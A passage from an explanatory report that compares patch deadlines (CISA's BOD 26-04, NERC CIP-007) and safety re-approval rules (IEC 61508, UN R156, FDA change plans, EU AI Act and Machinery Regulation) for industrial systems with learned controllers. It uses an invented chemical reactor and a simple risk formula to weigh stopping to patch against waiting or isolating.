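- Can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the system, or only partial control?

The agency answers the question about exposure, and CISA publishes answers to the other three.

Press and company accounts differ on which answers lead to the shortest deadline. CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE*, a guide for agencies from a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, sets out all 16 combinations. They reduce to a fairly simple pattern:

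| Deadline | Answers that lead to it |
| --- | --- |
| 3 days | At least three of: exposed, known exploited, automatable, total control |
| 14 days | Known exploited, alone or with one other; or exposed, with automatable or total control |
| 60 days | Exposed alone; automatable alone; automatable with total control |
| Next major upgrade or rebuild | None of the four; total control alone |

A flaw that meets three of the four criteria gets the three-day deadline, though CyberScoop's example meets all four. If a flaw is known to be exploited, allows total control and meets at least one of the other two criteria, the agency must also investigate whether anyone has already broken in. Nozomi Networks' *How to Meet the OMB M-26-14 and CISA BOD 26-04 Cybersecurity Requirements* describes this tier too broadly, as covering exploited flaws that could give total control. Such a flaw gets 14 days if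 the system isn't exposed and attackers can't automate the attack.

Suppose a federal agency ran the invented reactor, and its control computer had a flaw that would give an attacker total control but was hard to exploit automatically. If the computer were isolated and nobody had used the flaw, the agency could wait for the next major upgrade. If the computer were on the internet, the agency would have 14 days to fix it. That deadline would drop to three days once attackers had used the flaw somewhere and CISA had listed it. Taking the computer off the internet would then extend the deadline to 14 days, still long before a shutdown eight months away. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* confirms that removing a system from the internet can change its deadline. But if attackers are already using a flaw, can automate the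 attack and can gain total control, the agency has three days whether or not the system is on the internet.

A quick repair can also destroy evidence that investigators need. Under CISA's guidance, as Inside Privacy summarises it, agencies should collect the evidence held in a computer's memory before patching, because switching the computer off erases it. The Triton malware altered firmware in the controllers' memory, so a hurried restart at the plant it attacked might have destroyed some of the evidence.

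Agencies had until 7 December 2026 to put the deadlines into practice, but CISA was already setting short ones before then. On 25 November it added ten flaws to its catalogue, including three in Danfoss controllers that supervise refrigeration systems. Agencies had to fix eight of the ten by 28 November and the other two by 9 December, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos alertó por 10 fallas que hackers ya explotan en comunicaciones* (2026). One of the Danfoss flaws lets an attacker run commands remotely. An intruder could presumably use it to let a cold store warm up, but a faulty patch could also cause the store to warm.

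The directive's four questions don't cover what the equipment controls, whether it can stop safely or how well anyone has tested the patch. Claroty's *Does BOD 26-04 Go Far Enough for CPS Security*, from a company that sells protection for industrial systems, accepts accelerated fixes for office computers but calls them untenable for equipment that controls physical processes. "Untenable" seems too strong for a refrigeration controller whose cold store stays cold for a few hours without it. But a three-day deadline would probably force a reactor with no usable fallback to shut down.

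CISA says it publishes its three answers for every catalogued flaw, but Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, found them for only 45.8% of flaws in June. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells its own answers, but if the count is right, agencies have to rate most flaws themselves.

### Who has to comply

The directive binds about a hundred federal civilian agencies. It excludes national security systems and some military and intelligence systems, and applies to contractors only through their contracts. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, aligned its rules with the directive by the same December date. Private utilities, city water systems, pipelines and chemical plants do not have to follow it, as Ampyx Cyber's *Would a CISA OT Directive Regulate Utilities?* explains. CISA encourages them to adopt it.

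Nozomi Networks reads the directive as covering operational technology that is part of an agency's information system, such as the heating and door controls of a federal building. On that reading, a ventilation controller has the same deadlines as an email server, but agencies may not know that they own the controller. Ampyx Cyber cites a September 2026 federal audit that found only 7 of 22 civilian agencies had fully met the requirements for listing their networked devices.

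In October an industry group, the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, asked CISA for a separate OT directive. It would require agencies to put a senior official in charge of OT, change default passwords, separate their networks and keep backups. Ampyx Cyber's summary of the proposal does not list patching. The coalition cited attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 states. Greig (2026) reports in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* that many of the affected devices should never have been on the internet and had default passwords or none at all.

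CISA does not appear to have issued an OT directive by early December. It promised better OT security in its late-October strategy, but Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out of US critical* (2026) mentions no OT directive in its summary of the strategy. A new directive might also change less than its name suggests, because CISA cannot enforce one. According to an official audit cited by Ampyx Cyber, 88 of 102 agencies had not fully implemented an earlier directive, on cloud security, by its deadline, and 78 still hadn't nearly eight months later.

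### The grid's 35-day rule

In North America, CIP-007, a standard set by the grid reliability organisation NERC, gives power companies deadlines for dealing with security patches. Owners of the more important grid control systems must check for new patches at least once every 35 days. Within 35 days of completing each check, they must either install each applicable patch or adopt a dated plan to reduce the risk in another way.

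A patch that comes out the day after a check could therefore wait 70 days before the company has to act, and even then a plan is enough. The company sets the plan's end date, so it can lawfully wait for the next planned outage if it protects the equipment in the meantime. This suits machinery that is hard to stop. However, unlike the federal deadlines, the period doesn't shorten when attackers begin using a flaw, and 70 days is much longer than Mandiant's five. Power companies can also be fined for breaking the NERC rule, whereas CISA's directive carries no penalty.

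### Comparing the risks of stopping and waiting

Neither set of deadlines compares the danger of an attack with the danger of the repair. A simple rule can do so if an attack, a faulty patch and a bad restart would all do equally serious harm. Let λ be the chance each month that an attacker uses the flaw to cause harm, and T the number of months until the planned shutdown. The patch itself has a chance q_now of causing harm if it goes in today and q_later if it goes in at the shutdown. The extra stop and restart has a chance s of causing harm.

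Stopping and patching now carries a risk of q_now + s. Waiting carries a risk of λT + q_later. The owner should therefore stop and patch now if

λT > (q_now − q_later) + s

For the reactor, take the invented values T = 8, q_now = 0.003, q_later = 0.001 and s = 0.004. The right side is 0.006. If λ is 0.0005, the left side is 0.004, so the owner should wait. If λ is 0.005, the left side is 0.04, and stopping now is clearly better. The two sides are equal at λ = 0.00075, which is slightly less than a 1% chance of a harmful attack per year.

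The time until the next shutdown can matter as much as the threat. With λ at 0.005, waiting is still better if the shutdown is less than about five weeks away.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that a successful attack would do as much damage as a faulty patch or a bad restart. If it would do more than one and a half times as much, the owner should stop now even when λ is 0.0005. An attacker trying to disable a plant's trip, as Triton's makers did, could do far more damage than that. But if the flaw only allows someone to read temperatures, an attack would do less damage than a bad restart, and the owner can wait.

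Patches that don't justify a shutdown individually may justify one together. Suppose five patches are waiting, each for a flaw with λ at 0.0005, and none justifies a stop by itself. Waiting adds 5 × 0.004 = 0.020 to the risk, while stopping once to install all five adds 5 × 0.002 + 0.004 = 0.014. The owner should stop once and install all five, provided the flaws are separate ways to cause harm. If an attacker needs the same password to exploit any of them, adding the five risks counts some attacks more than once.

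At the planned shutdown, the patch needs no extra restart, so never installing it is much harder to justify. If the owner plans to replace the controller in five years, leaving out the patch is safer only if 60λ is less than q_later. With q_later at 0.001, λ would have to be below about one in 60,000 a month. A value that low may be realistic for a flaw that an attacker can use only by standing at the controller with a special cable. The federal directive similarly postpones a fix to the next major upgrade only if the system isn't exposed, nobody is known to have exploited the flaw and attackers can't automate the attack.

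### Isolating the reactor

A compensating control lowers the risk from a flaw without fixing the flaw. The most common one is to block the attacker's access, for example by taking the equipment off the internet or closing a port at the firewall. Infobae reports that Mitel, which makes communications software, advised customers who could not install its November patch to restrict outside access to the affected component.

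If isolating the reactor's network blocked nine in ten harmful attacks, λ would fall from 0.005 to 0.0005 and waiting for the shutdown would again be better than stopping now. With these values, waiting is better only if isolation blocks at least 85% of attacks. Isolation would also protect against undiscovered flaws, as long as attackers needed the same route to exploit them.

Isolation can also be incomplete, as it was at the plant that Triton attacked. Firewalls and routers run software that has flaws too, and CISA's November additions included a flaw in Juniper routers that lets a remote attacker run commands with the highest privileges. So a plant that relies on isolation has to patch its network equipment quickly. This is usually easier than patching the reactor's controls, because the process can keep running while a router restarts, unless the controller depends on the connection.

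Some learned controllers depend on an outside network connection. Isolating a site that uses a cloud-based model like Google's, for example, would switch off the learned controller. Driverless cars also need a connection for remote staff, map changes and updates. Their owners can restrict who may connect, but they can't leave a fleet offline for months.

### Patching on the fallback controller

If the flaw is in the learned controller or the software under it, staff can patch it while the reactor runs on its PID loop. Suppose a planned handover has a 0.0002 chance of causing harm, compared with 0.004 for a full stop and restart. The right side of the rule then falls from 0.006 to 0.0022, and patching now is better than waiting even when λ is only 0.0005.

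The table gives the total chance of harm for each choice, in cases per 1,000, assuming that isolation blocks nine in ten attacks and causes no harm itself.

| Choice | λ = 0.0005 | λ = 0.005 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop and patch now | 7 | 7 |
| Wait for the shutdown | 5 | 41 |
| Isolate the network and wait | 1.4 | 5 |
| Patch now on the PID loop | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Patching while the PID loop is in control carries less than half the risk of stopping to patch, whatever the value of λ. It isn't possible if the flaw is in the PID loop or in a computer that both controllers share. It also requires a working PID loop, and staff will know that the loop works only if they have used it recently.

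The owner can also leave the learned controller disconnected for a while and wait for other users to report problems with the patch. Feed has to be cut by a tenth while the PID loop is in control, so ten days on it lose as much output as a 24-hour restart. Running on it for all eight months would lose about 24 days of full production, which few owners would accept. A week or two would be enough to hear about any fault that appears as quickly as the one in CrowdStrike's file.

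Disconnecting the learned controller removes the danger only if its computer can no longer reach anything else. If staff switch the valve to the PID loop but leave the computer on the plant network, an intruder could still use the flaw to break into it and attack other equipment.

### Patch faster or reduce exposure first?

The main argument for faster patching is that a patch removes the flaw itself. It still works if a contractor plugs an infected laptop into the isolated network or someone forgets to close a supplier's remote connection. AI tools make such mistakes more dangerous by letting attackers search more organisations and try more routes into each. CISA's alert advises organisations to install updates promptly, starting with the riskiest flaws. If that isn't feasible, it suggests removing the equipment or using compensating controls.

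Those who favour reducing exposure first can cite the same alert, which lists limiting internet-facing equipment before patching. Most of the attacks on water systems in 2026 relied on open connections and missing passwords, which a patch would not have fixed. According to ITPro's summary of the NCSC's annual report, 88% of incidents at large organisations began through public-facing applications, remote services, phishing or misuse of valid accounts. Patching helps with the first two but does little against a stolen password. Reducing exposure also helps with the many industrial flaws that have no patch, and it rarely requires stopping the process.

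When estimating λ in the rule, the owner should count only attacks that the patch would prevent. If anyone on the plant network can command the coolant valve without a password, fixing a flaw in the valve's controller hardly changes the danger, so λ for that patch may be close to zero even if the plant is very likely to be attacked. An owner who estimated λ from news of attacks on similar plants would probably overestimate the patch's benefit and might order a risky restart for little gain.

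### Estimating λ and q

Nobody publishes λ for a chemical reactor. An owner could estimate it by multiplying smaller guesses, such as a 1% chance each month that an attacker gets onto the plant network, a 20% chance that this attacker uses the flaw, and a 25% chance that the attack then causes harm. That gives a λ of 0.0005 per month. If AI tools made intrusions ten times as frequent, λ would be 0.005 and the rule would favour stopping now. Neither CISA nor the NCSC has published a figure showing whether the increase is closer to twofold or tenfold.

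EPSS, a public scoring system, estimates the chance that someone will exploit a given flaw somewhere in the next 30 days. It helps with ranking flaws, but λ is the chance of physical harm at one particular plant, which is usually much smaller. An owner can't establish λ from past experience either. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that λ was below 0.00075 would take 4,000 months without a harmful attack, or about 333 years at one plant. Several hundred similar plants could accumulate those months in a year, but the result might not hold for future attackers.

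The chance that a patch causes harm is somewhat easier to study because installations happen more often and staff can test patches beforehand. Still, showing that q_now is no higher than 0.003 would take about 1,000 installations without harm. One plant installing twenty patches a year would need 50 years, and the results might not apply to the next patch because each patch is different.

Rushing a fix probably raises q_now. After several outages in November 2026, Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security told CNA that emergency patches often go into core systems within hours, without full testing. The causes of the outages were still unclear, so the outages are weak evidence. Help Net Security advises testing patches on less critical systems first, even under pressure to move quickly.

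Waiting may lower q less than owners expect. According to Help Net Security, a fault in a July software update caused the Microsoft 365 outage of 12–13 November, which affected about 80% of the service's customers. The fault appeared only when the load rose above the level Microsoft had tested, so customers who watched the update for three months would have seen nothing wrong. For the reactor, q_later should be well below q_now only if staff use the eight months to test the fix, including under conditions such as a hot afternoon at full feed.

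In *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002) used data to estimate when to install a patch. They compared the falling risk that the patch is faulty with the rising risk of an attack, and found that 10 and 30 days after release were good times to install it. Their data came from ordinary computers and is more than twenty years old. If attacks now begin within days, the best time is probably earlier, at least for exposed systems. Nobody seems to have repeated the calculation for control equipment, where stopping the process carries its own risk.

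This uncertainty weakens the case for a universal patch deadline more than the case for reducing exposure. Stopping the reactor to patch increases total risk at λ = 0.0005 but prevents a much larger risk than it adds at λ = 0.005. Isolation lowers the risk in both cases, as long as the process can run without the connection. For a plant like the reactor, it therefore makes sense to close outside connections first, patch the learned controller soon while the PID loop runs the process, and leave patches that need a full stop for the planned shutdown. The case for fast patching is stronger for equipment that has to stay connected, such as a robotaxi fleet, because the owner can't isolate it while waiting to patch.

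The owner can revise a decision to wait if, for example, CISA lists the flaw as exploited or a supplier reports that the patch has caused trouble elsewhere. Staff should agree in advance which news would make them disconnect the equipment or stop the plant, and who may give the order at night. They should not rely on spotting an intruder in time. MeriTalk reports on research by Elastic, which sells security software, in which attackers began using stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection.

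## When does an update need fresh safety approval?

Safety approval applies to one tested version of a system, and every patch creates a new version. Suppose an assessor has approved the invented reactor's safety monitor after a month of tests. A security patch for the monitor's computer then arrives with a three-day deadline, the same as the shortest one for American federal agencies. The owner can't repeat the tests in three days, so they must either run a patched monitor that nobody has approved or miss the deadline and keep running one with a known flaw.

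Standards and laws mostly match how much new approval an update needs to the size of the change. That works when engineers can tell what a change affects, which is hard when the change is a new set of weights.

### Retesting in proportion

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for the functional safety of electronic and programmable equipment, and IEC 61511 applies the same ideas to process plants. Both require an impact analysis before anyone changes a safety system. Engineers describe the change and identify the functions, modules and hazards it could affect. They return to the earliest development stage that the change affects and repeat the work from there.

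If a technician corrects a coding error in the reactor's trip, the work restarts at the coding stage and includes retesting that module and any others that use it. If the owner wants to lower the trip threshold from 200 °C to 195 °C, the work restarts at the safety requirements, because somebody has to show that 195 °C is the right value. IEC 61511 also calls for a functional safety assessment after a modification.

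The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4, the strictest. From level 2 upwards, it lists dynamic reconfiguration (software that rearranges itself while running) and the use of AI to correct faults as "not recommended". The advice against dynamic reconfiguration helps to explain why Mugarza and colleagues found no online updating technique that complied with safety standards.

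IEC TR 62443-2-3, a technical report from 2015, describes a separate procedure for security patches. The supplier of a control system tests each third-party patch, such as one for Windows, on its product and tells owners whether the two are compatible. The owner then tests, authorises and installs the patch, and checks the installation. A compatible patch leaves the product running, but the trip may still act too late, so the owner also needs the impact analysis, ideally before authorising the patch.

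The analysis can be short for a patch to the Linux system under the reactor's neural network. The weights stay the same, so engineers mainly have to check that commands still arrive on time and that the PID loop still takes over when they don't. If the network is retrained, they have to assume that any response may have changed, so a proportionate retest is a full one. Constrained editing could reduce the retesting, at least for the region its proof covers.

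### What the AI standards add

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, classifies AI by its influence on safety. In the most demanding uses, AI carries out part of a safety function. At level C, it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, while at level D it is separated well enough to have no effect. The reactor's learned controller could be at level C or D, depending on how its designers have isolated it from the monitor and the trip.

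The report also sorts AI technology into three classes, based on whether it can be assessed with existing safety standards, can be assessed only with additional methods, or can't be assessed even with those methods. It offers guidance, not requirements that an assessor could certify against. For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) treats training data as part of the design and extends the safety argument into operation. Under that approach, retraining a model means rechecking the data and the safety argument as well as the code. Neither document sets a general limit on how much a model may change before its approval lapses.

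### Approving the maker's update process

Vehicle regulators in Europe, Japan and many other countries must approve a type of car before its maker can sell it. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156*, in force since 22 January 2021, also requires makers to get approval for how they manage software updates. The EU has applied it to new types of car since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. For trailers, the EU dates are July 2024 for new types and July 2026 for new registrations, according to Haldex's *What is R156?*, a supplier's guide.

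The maker must show the authority that it can identify the software in each vehicle, deliver updates securely and judge their effects. If an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or reach a safe state. The certificate for the maker's update management system lasts at most three years without an extension, according to Intecs Solutions (2021), an engineering company.

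itemis, which sells software tools to carmakers, explains that they have to assess whether each update affects the existing type approval or requires an extension. An identification number, the RXSWIN, links the approval to the software versions it is based on. Zastrow (2021), from the carmaker Stellantis, lists an extension or a new approval as a necessary step for updates that affect the approval. National registration law also has to allow such updates to cars already on the road.

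Most security patches can therefore go out as soon as the maker has finished its own assessment. The process depends on that assessment being right, and a maker that overlooked an interaction like the one behind Waymo's school-bus fault would probably judge the update harmless. The UN regulation did not apply to Waymo, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles and the federal regulator steps in afterwards, through investigations and recalls.

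The UN rules are still changing. In May 2026, a working group was reviewing proposals on how long existing approvals stay valid, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle regulations.

### Approving a set of changes in advance

The FDA, the American regulator of medical devices, lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with a device. Under the current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, August 2025), a plan describes the intended changes, how each will be made and tested, and their expected benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new marketing application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

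Suppose the maker of an automated insulin pump plans to retrain its dosing model every year on new glucose records. Its plan might keep the maximum dose fixed and require each new version to do at least as well as the old one for both children and adults. The maker can release a version that passes. A version that does better for adults but worse for children fails the plan's test, so the maker can't release it under the plan. A version with a higher maximum dose is outside the plan.

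This is probably the clearest arrangement for routine retraining, because the regulator sees the pass mark before anyone knows the result. It is less useful for emergency repairs, since a maker can't describe a flaw nobody has found yet. The maker could include a general method for retraining after a fault, but the broader the plan, the harder it is for the regulator to judge every change it would allow.

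### Reassessing after a substantial modification

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment, the procedure that shows it meets the legal requirements, after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For a system that keeps learning, changes that the provider specified in advance do not count, an exception that works much like an FDA predetermined change control plan.

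Routine retraining is harder to classify. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) treats as unclear the case of a recruitment model that a company retrains on each year's new applications. The data are of the same kind as before, but performance may shift slightly between groups of applicants. As of June 2026, the European Commission had not yet published its guidelines on the question. The paper comes from CERRE, a research centre whose series on the Act had support or input from Apple and Microsoft.

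CERRE also notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad one takes more work at the start but leaves fewer changes to reassess later. Even a change anticipated in the first assessment can cause problems in other systems. In CERRE's hospital example, a planned update recalibrates a model that scores patients' surgical risk. Two other systems use those scores, and the new scores may fall outside the range that those systems' makers tested. No single product has undergone a substantial modification, but the combination may be less safe. The reactor would have a similar problem if a learned controller upstream received a permitted update and began sending feed at a temperature new to the reactor's controller.

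The test for machinery is narrower. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines a substantial modification as a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The new hazard or increased risk must also require either new guards or protective devices that alter the safety controls, or extra measures for stability or strength.

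Suppose a factory retrains a robot arm's controller and the arm now moves faster near people. If the factory has to add a light curtain and connect it to the safety controls, the change is substantial. If the existing guards are enough, the change isn't substantial, even though the arm is somewhat more dangerous. The employer's duties under workplace safety law still apply. A business that makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for the affected machine, so a plant could unintentionally take on those duties by retraining its own controller.

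Machinery makers will also have to build record-keeping into their machines. Each machine must identify the software it needs to run safely and collect evidence of changes to its software. It must also be able to log new versions of its safety software and keep that log for five years after each upload. These records would make it much easier to tell which version was running when something went wrong.

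### What applies in December 2026

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, instead pushes makers towards more updates. It covers most products that contain software and connect to a device or network, including industrial controllers, but not cars or medical devices, which have their own rules. The maker must fix vulnerabilities without delay and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. Where technically feasible, it must send them separately from updates that change what the product does. A security update that only lowers the risk and leaves the product's purpose unchanged does not normally count as a substantial modification under this Act. But the Act does not oblige a plant to install the update, and a controller that runs for twenty years may lose support while it is still in use.

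*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties because standards and national authorities weren't ready. It also moved machinery out of the Act's direct scope, and the Commission now has to write equivalent AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation. Harmonised standards for AI in machinery do not exist yet, according to EUROGIP, a French occupational-safety body.

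| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| UN Regulation 156 | In force since 22 January 2021 |
| FDA guidance on change plans | Current version dates from August 2025 |
| Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027; the 2006 directive applies until then |
| AI Act, high-risk uses such as water and electricity supply | Duties apply from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | Duties apply from 2 August 2028 |
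| AI requirements for machinery | Due to apply by 2 August 2028 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; main duties from 11 December 2027 |

The postponement also affects older systems, because an AI system already on the market before its compliance date falls under the high-risk duties only if its design later changes significantly. The European Union extends this exemption to new units of the same model as long as the design stays unchanged. Systems for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. A water company with an ageing learned controller would therefore have a reason not to improve it, since a major retraining could bring the whole system under the Act.

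### Three updates compared

The table shows whether each update would need fresh approval. The entries assume that the EU rules already apply. They are interpretations, because regulators have published few decisions on learned controllers.

| Update | Car, UN Regulation 156 | Insulin pump, FDA | High-risk system, AI Act | Machine, Machinery Regulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operating-system patch | Usually not | Usually not, if it only improves security | Probably not | Very unlikely |
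| Retrained model, same limits | Yes, if it affects the type approval | No, if the plan covers it and it passes | No, if foreseen; otherwise unclear | Only if it requires new protection |
| Changed safety monitor | Probably an extension | Probably a new submission | Probably, unless foreseen | Only if it requires new protection |

Patching an operating system is the easiest case, but the AI Act's preamble gives replacing it as an example of a change that may call for a new assessment. A plant that patches one version for ten years and then has to move to the next could therefore face reassessment when it moves.

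The approaches differ most on the retrained model, which can behave differently even when its limits stay the same. The earlier faulty update to the reactor's controller, which corrected temperature deviations too weakly, could have stayed within every limit on the valve while the reactor slowly overheated. An FDA plan works well here if its tests cover the whole feedback loop. Under the Machinery Regulation, the same update might never count as a substantial modification, because repairing the model would fix the fault without adding a guard.

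A change to the safety monitor usually deserves the most scrutiny. Backup and fail-safe plans are among the ways to make a system robust under the AI Act, so changing them could affect compliance. But raising a machine's switching threshold might not be a substantial modification under the Machinery Regulation if it required no new protective device. Either way, the owner should still do the impact analysis that IEC 61508 requires.

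Companies can sometimes carry out a fresh safety approval themselves. For AI that is a safety component in water, gas, heating or electricity supply, the provider does the AI Act assessment. Most machinery makers can do their own assessment under the Machinery Regulation, but an outside body must do it where self-evolving machine learning performs a safety function. It is debatable whether that includes a network whose weights stay fixed between occasional retrainings.

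None of these approaches fits the invented reactor neatly. In the United States, its owner would mainly have to follow process-safety rules, which require a written procedure for managing changes other than like-for-like replacements. In the EU, the answer could depend on whether the learned controller is a safety component. The EU now excludes software that only optimises performance from its definition of a safety function, but a component also counts as a safety component if its failure endangers people or property. The owner could argue that a failed controller endangers nobody because the trip would stop the reactor, but that argument holds only if the trip is independent.

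### Keeping the approved part out of the patch

Designers can avoid much of the conflict by separating the software that needs frequent patches from the software that needs approval. The reactor's network, with its libraries and outside connections, would run separately from the approved monitor, PID loop and trip. The approved software would accept only one number from the network, the proposed valve opening, and would reject it if it arrived late or would take the reactor outside its recoverable set.

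The impact analysis for a Linux patch can then stop at that connection. Engineers check that the number still has the same format and arrives on time, and that the approved side still rejects bad values. Suppose the plant gets 20 patches a year, 17 of them for the learned side, and that a full safety retest takes ten working days while a check of the connection takes one. Separation would then cut testing from 200 working days a year to 47, with 17 days for connection checks and 30 for full retests of the other three patches.

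If safety software and ordinary software share a computer, IEC 61508 requires engineers to treat all of it as safety software unless they can show that a failure in the ordinary part can't harm the safety part. They have to rule out interference in memory, where one program overwrites another's data, and in time, where one program takes processor time that another needs. Nesti and colleagues' hypervisor is one way to provide both kinds of protection. Using separate computers makes this easier to show but costs more.

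### How separation can fail

Critics of this approach can object that the monitor and the neural network share hardware. Programs on different processor cores often use the same memory connection, so a busy program can slow another without touching its data. Suppose the monitor needs 1.2 ms of a 2 ms cycle. If a patch makes the neural network use memory more heavily, and the monitor takes 70% longer as a result, it needs 2.04 ms and misses its deadline even though its own code is unchanged. Aviation regulators expect makers of multicore aircraft computers to identify and control such interference.

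Processor flaws can also cross the boundary. If a flaw like Meltdown affected the reactor's shared chip, the patch might have to go into the hypervisor, which the approved side also depends on.

Shared sensors are a problem even with separate computers. Suppose the network and the monitor read the same thermometer, and an update smooths its readings to give the network a steadier signal. If smoothing delays the reading by 30 seconds and the reactor is warming by 4 °C a minute, the monitor receives a reading of 188 °C when the mixture has already reached 190 °C. That 2 °C error uses up the entire margin between the monitor's threshold and the PID loop's limit. An impact analysis that covered only the monitor's software would miss this.

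Despite these objections, separation still works where the protection has its own hardware, as the reactor's trip should. But even a trip with its own sensor, logic and valve was approved on an assumption about how often it would have to act. Under IEC 61511, a plant can't assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours. For a reactor that runs 8,000 hours a year, that is one failure every 12.5 years. At that rate, if the trip fails to act once in 200 demands and nothing else intervenes, an accident would happen about once in 2,500 years.

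Now suppose a retrained controller drives the reactor to its trip threshold once a year. The trip is unchanged and its approval is still valid, but the expected interval between accidents has fallen to 200 years. After an update, staff should record each demand on the trip and each time the monitor switches to the PID loop, then compare the counts with the rates assumed in the safety assessment. Demands on the trip are so rare that staff would learn more from the switches.
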